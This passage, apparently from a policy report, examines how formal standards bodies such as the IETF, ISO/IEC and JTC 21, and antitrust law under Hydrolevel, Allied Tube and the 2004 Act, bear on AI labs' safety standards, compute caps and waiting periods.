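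The IETF worked on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, from 2014 to 2018 and produced 28 drafts. In 2016 a banking group asked it to keep an older method of exchanging keys, because banks relied on that method to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group refused, since the method would let a thief who stole a server's key decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Browser makers adopted TLS 1.3 quickly. Supporters of the banks' approach went to another standards body, ETSI, which published a variant that allowed the inspection. A lab that disliked a strict safety test might likewise look for a more lenient standards body.

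Other IETF standards have spread slowly. The IETF published the first specification for IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, in 1995. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users were connecting with it.

A standard can therefore go from first draft to publication without any executive sign-off. Companies decide later whether to build it into a product. Patents are a partial exception, because participants must disclose any that they know their employer holds on the technology they propose, which may involve the company's lawyers early.

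The arrangement works well for protocols because a browser maker benefits when other companies adopt the same protocol. It is much less likely to work for waiting periods, because a lab that waits alone falls behind its rivals.

### A standards body's liability for its volunteers

A standards body can be liable for what volunteers do in its name. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that most American states had written into law. The society relied on volunteers from industry to interpret the code.

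In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, lost an important customer to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay. John James, a vice president at McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the boiler code that covered these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurer, helped to plan a letter from McDonnell & Miller asking ASME about devices with a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

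ASME's leaders had not approved the scheme and the society gained nothing from it, but the Supreme Court still held the society liable by six votes to three. The volunteers had apparent authority because outsiders had good reason to take the letter as ASME's own view. The Court called organisations like ASME "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity" and thought that liability would encourage them to supervise their volunteers. The insurer and McDonnell & Miller's parent company had already settled.

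SAFA would face the same risk if it used lab employees to interpret its standards. Suppose an OpenAI employee on a SAFA committee drafts an official reply stating that a rival's open model cannot meet the safety test, and customers drop the model. SAFA and OpenAI could both be liable, even if SAFA's director had never seen the reply. SAFA could reduce the risk by having people without a competing product review each interpretation before it goes out. An informal working group has no legal personality, so a plaintiff would sue the companies directly.

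Following a standards body's rules is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim either. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against admitting plastic conduit to its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390 without breaking the association's rules. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law still applied to the steel conduit makers.

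### What the 2004 Act protects

*Hydrolevel* left standards bodies worried about triple damages. Congress gave them some relief in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, but only if their procedures have certain features:

- **Openness:** people with an interest in the subject can take part.
- **Balance:** no single group of interests dominates.
- **Due process:** participants get notice and a fair hearing, and can appeal.
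- **Consensus:** the body seeks general agreement and considers objections, but does not need unanimity.

Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn it automatically. If the body has also notified the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss from the body, not three times the loss.

Companies that take part in the work do not get this protection. The Act excludes participants from its definition of a standards development organisation, and it leaves their liability unchanged if their line of business is likely to benefit directly from the standard. If an unfair safety test cost a start-up $10 million, the standards body would owe up to $10 million, but a participating lab could owe $30 million. The distinction is reasonable, because a lab has more to gain than the body from excluding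 a competitor.

The Act does not cover exchanges about prices, costs, marketing or distribution that the standard does not reasonably require, and a discussion of release dates could easily fall into that category. It also does not cover agreements to divide markets or fix prices.

A working group of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly fail the balance requirement. SAFA might meet it if smaller developers, customers and independent researchers had real influence over its standards. Even then, the Act would protect SAFA but not the three labs, so it is a poor substitute for the exemption the companies wanted.

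### Compared with an informal group

| | Informal working group | ISO and IEC | JTC 21 | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months for a draft | About three years for 42001 | 41 months from request to legal effect for EN 18286 | Four years for TLS 1.3 |
| Access | People whom the companies invite | Experts whom national bodies nominate | National experts, plus consumer, union and other groups | Anyone |
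| Legitimacy | Depends on the members' reputation | National votes and appeals | National votes and a public enquiry | Public drafts, rough consensus and appeals |
| Legal effect | None by itself | Usually none, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Presumption of conformity once the Commission lists it | Usually none |

Informal groups are fast partly because they leave out people who might disagree. That is harmless for a shared vocabulary, which anyone can ignore, but it is a bigger problem for a test that decides who may sell a model, because excluded developers will have good reason to reject the result. Formal bodies spend much of their extra time on these disagreements, although JTC 21 was also delayed because the law was changing and it was short of resources.

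Staff can draft a method informally and then take it to a formal body. The joint committee of ISO and IEC lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification straight to a vote by national standards bodies, and the OpenDocument file format became an international standard this way in 2006. The Commission's October proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute to European work. For AI, this route could produce a draft in months and then put it to a vote by people the labs did not choose, but the later stages would be useful only if outsiders could still change the text.

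### Whether a standards body could limit pace

An ISO standard could in principle require developers to wait 30 days before using a new model in research, but the national bodies that vote on it could not make a lab follow it. The IETF would probably consider the subject outside its work on internet protocols. The European committee JTC 21 has less freedom than either when it writes harmonised standards, because these have to fit the AI Act. The Act sets no limit on pace and mostly does not apply to research before a model goes on the market.

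Limits on car noise show a more realistic division of labour. ISO 362 describes how to measure the noise of an accelerating car, including where to put the microphones and how fast to drive. European law builds on that method and sets the limit in decibels. That limit would mean little without the method, since the same car is quieter from further away.

A limit on AI training would depend on measurement in the same way. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act's duties begin. A lab uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. The run is 20% below the cap if only pretraining counts, but 20% above it if both stages count. Technical staff can write the counting rule, but their executives will probably give them instructions about it because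 the choice affects which labs have to slow down.

Waiting periods also need definitions. Without an agreed definition of a new model, for instance, a lab could avoid a 60-day wait by calling its latest model an update.

Formal bodies are less suited to writing tests of dangerous capabilities. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, while a test can become too easy for the best models within a year. Formal bodies also publish their standards, whereas Hassabis wanted his proposed body to keep its tests secret. A formal standard could set the parts of testing that change slowly and are safe to publish, such as how many attempts testers make, how much computing power they may use and how they report uncertainty. A testing body would then choose the questions and replace them as models improved.

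Unlike SAFA, the international committee SC 42 includes both China and the United States, so its experts could agree on how to count the operations used in training even while their governments disagree about slowing down. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, which gives both countries a reason to start from the same method if they regulate training runs. Each government would still decide whether to set a cap and how high.
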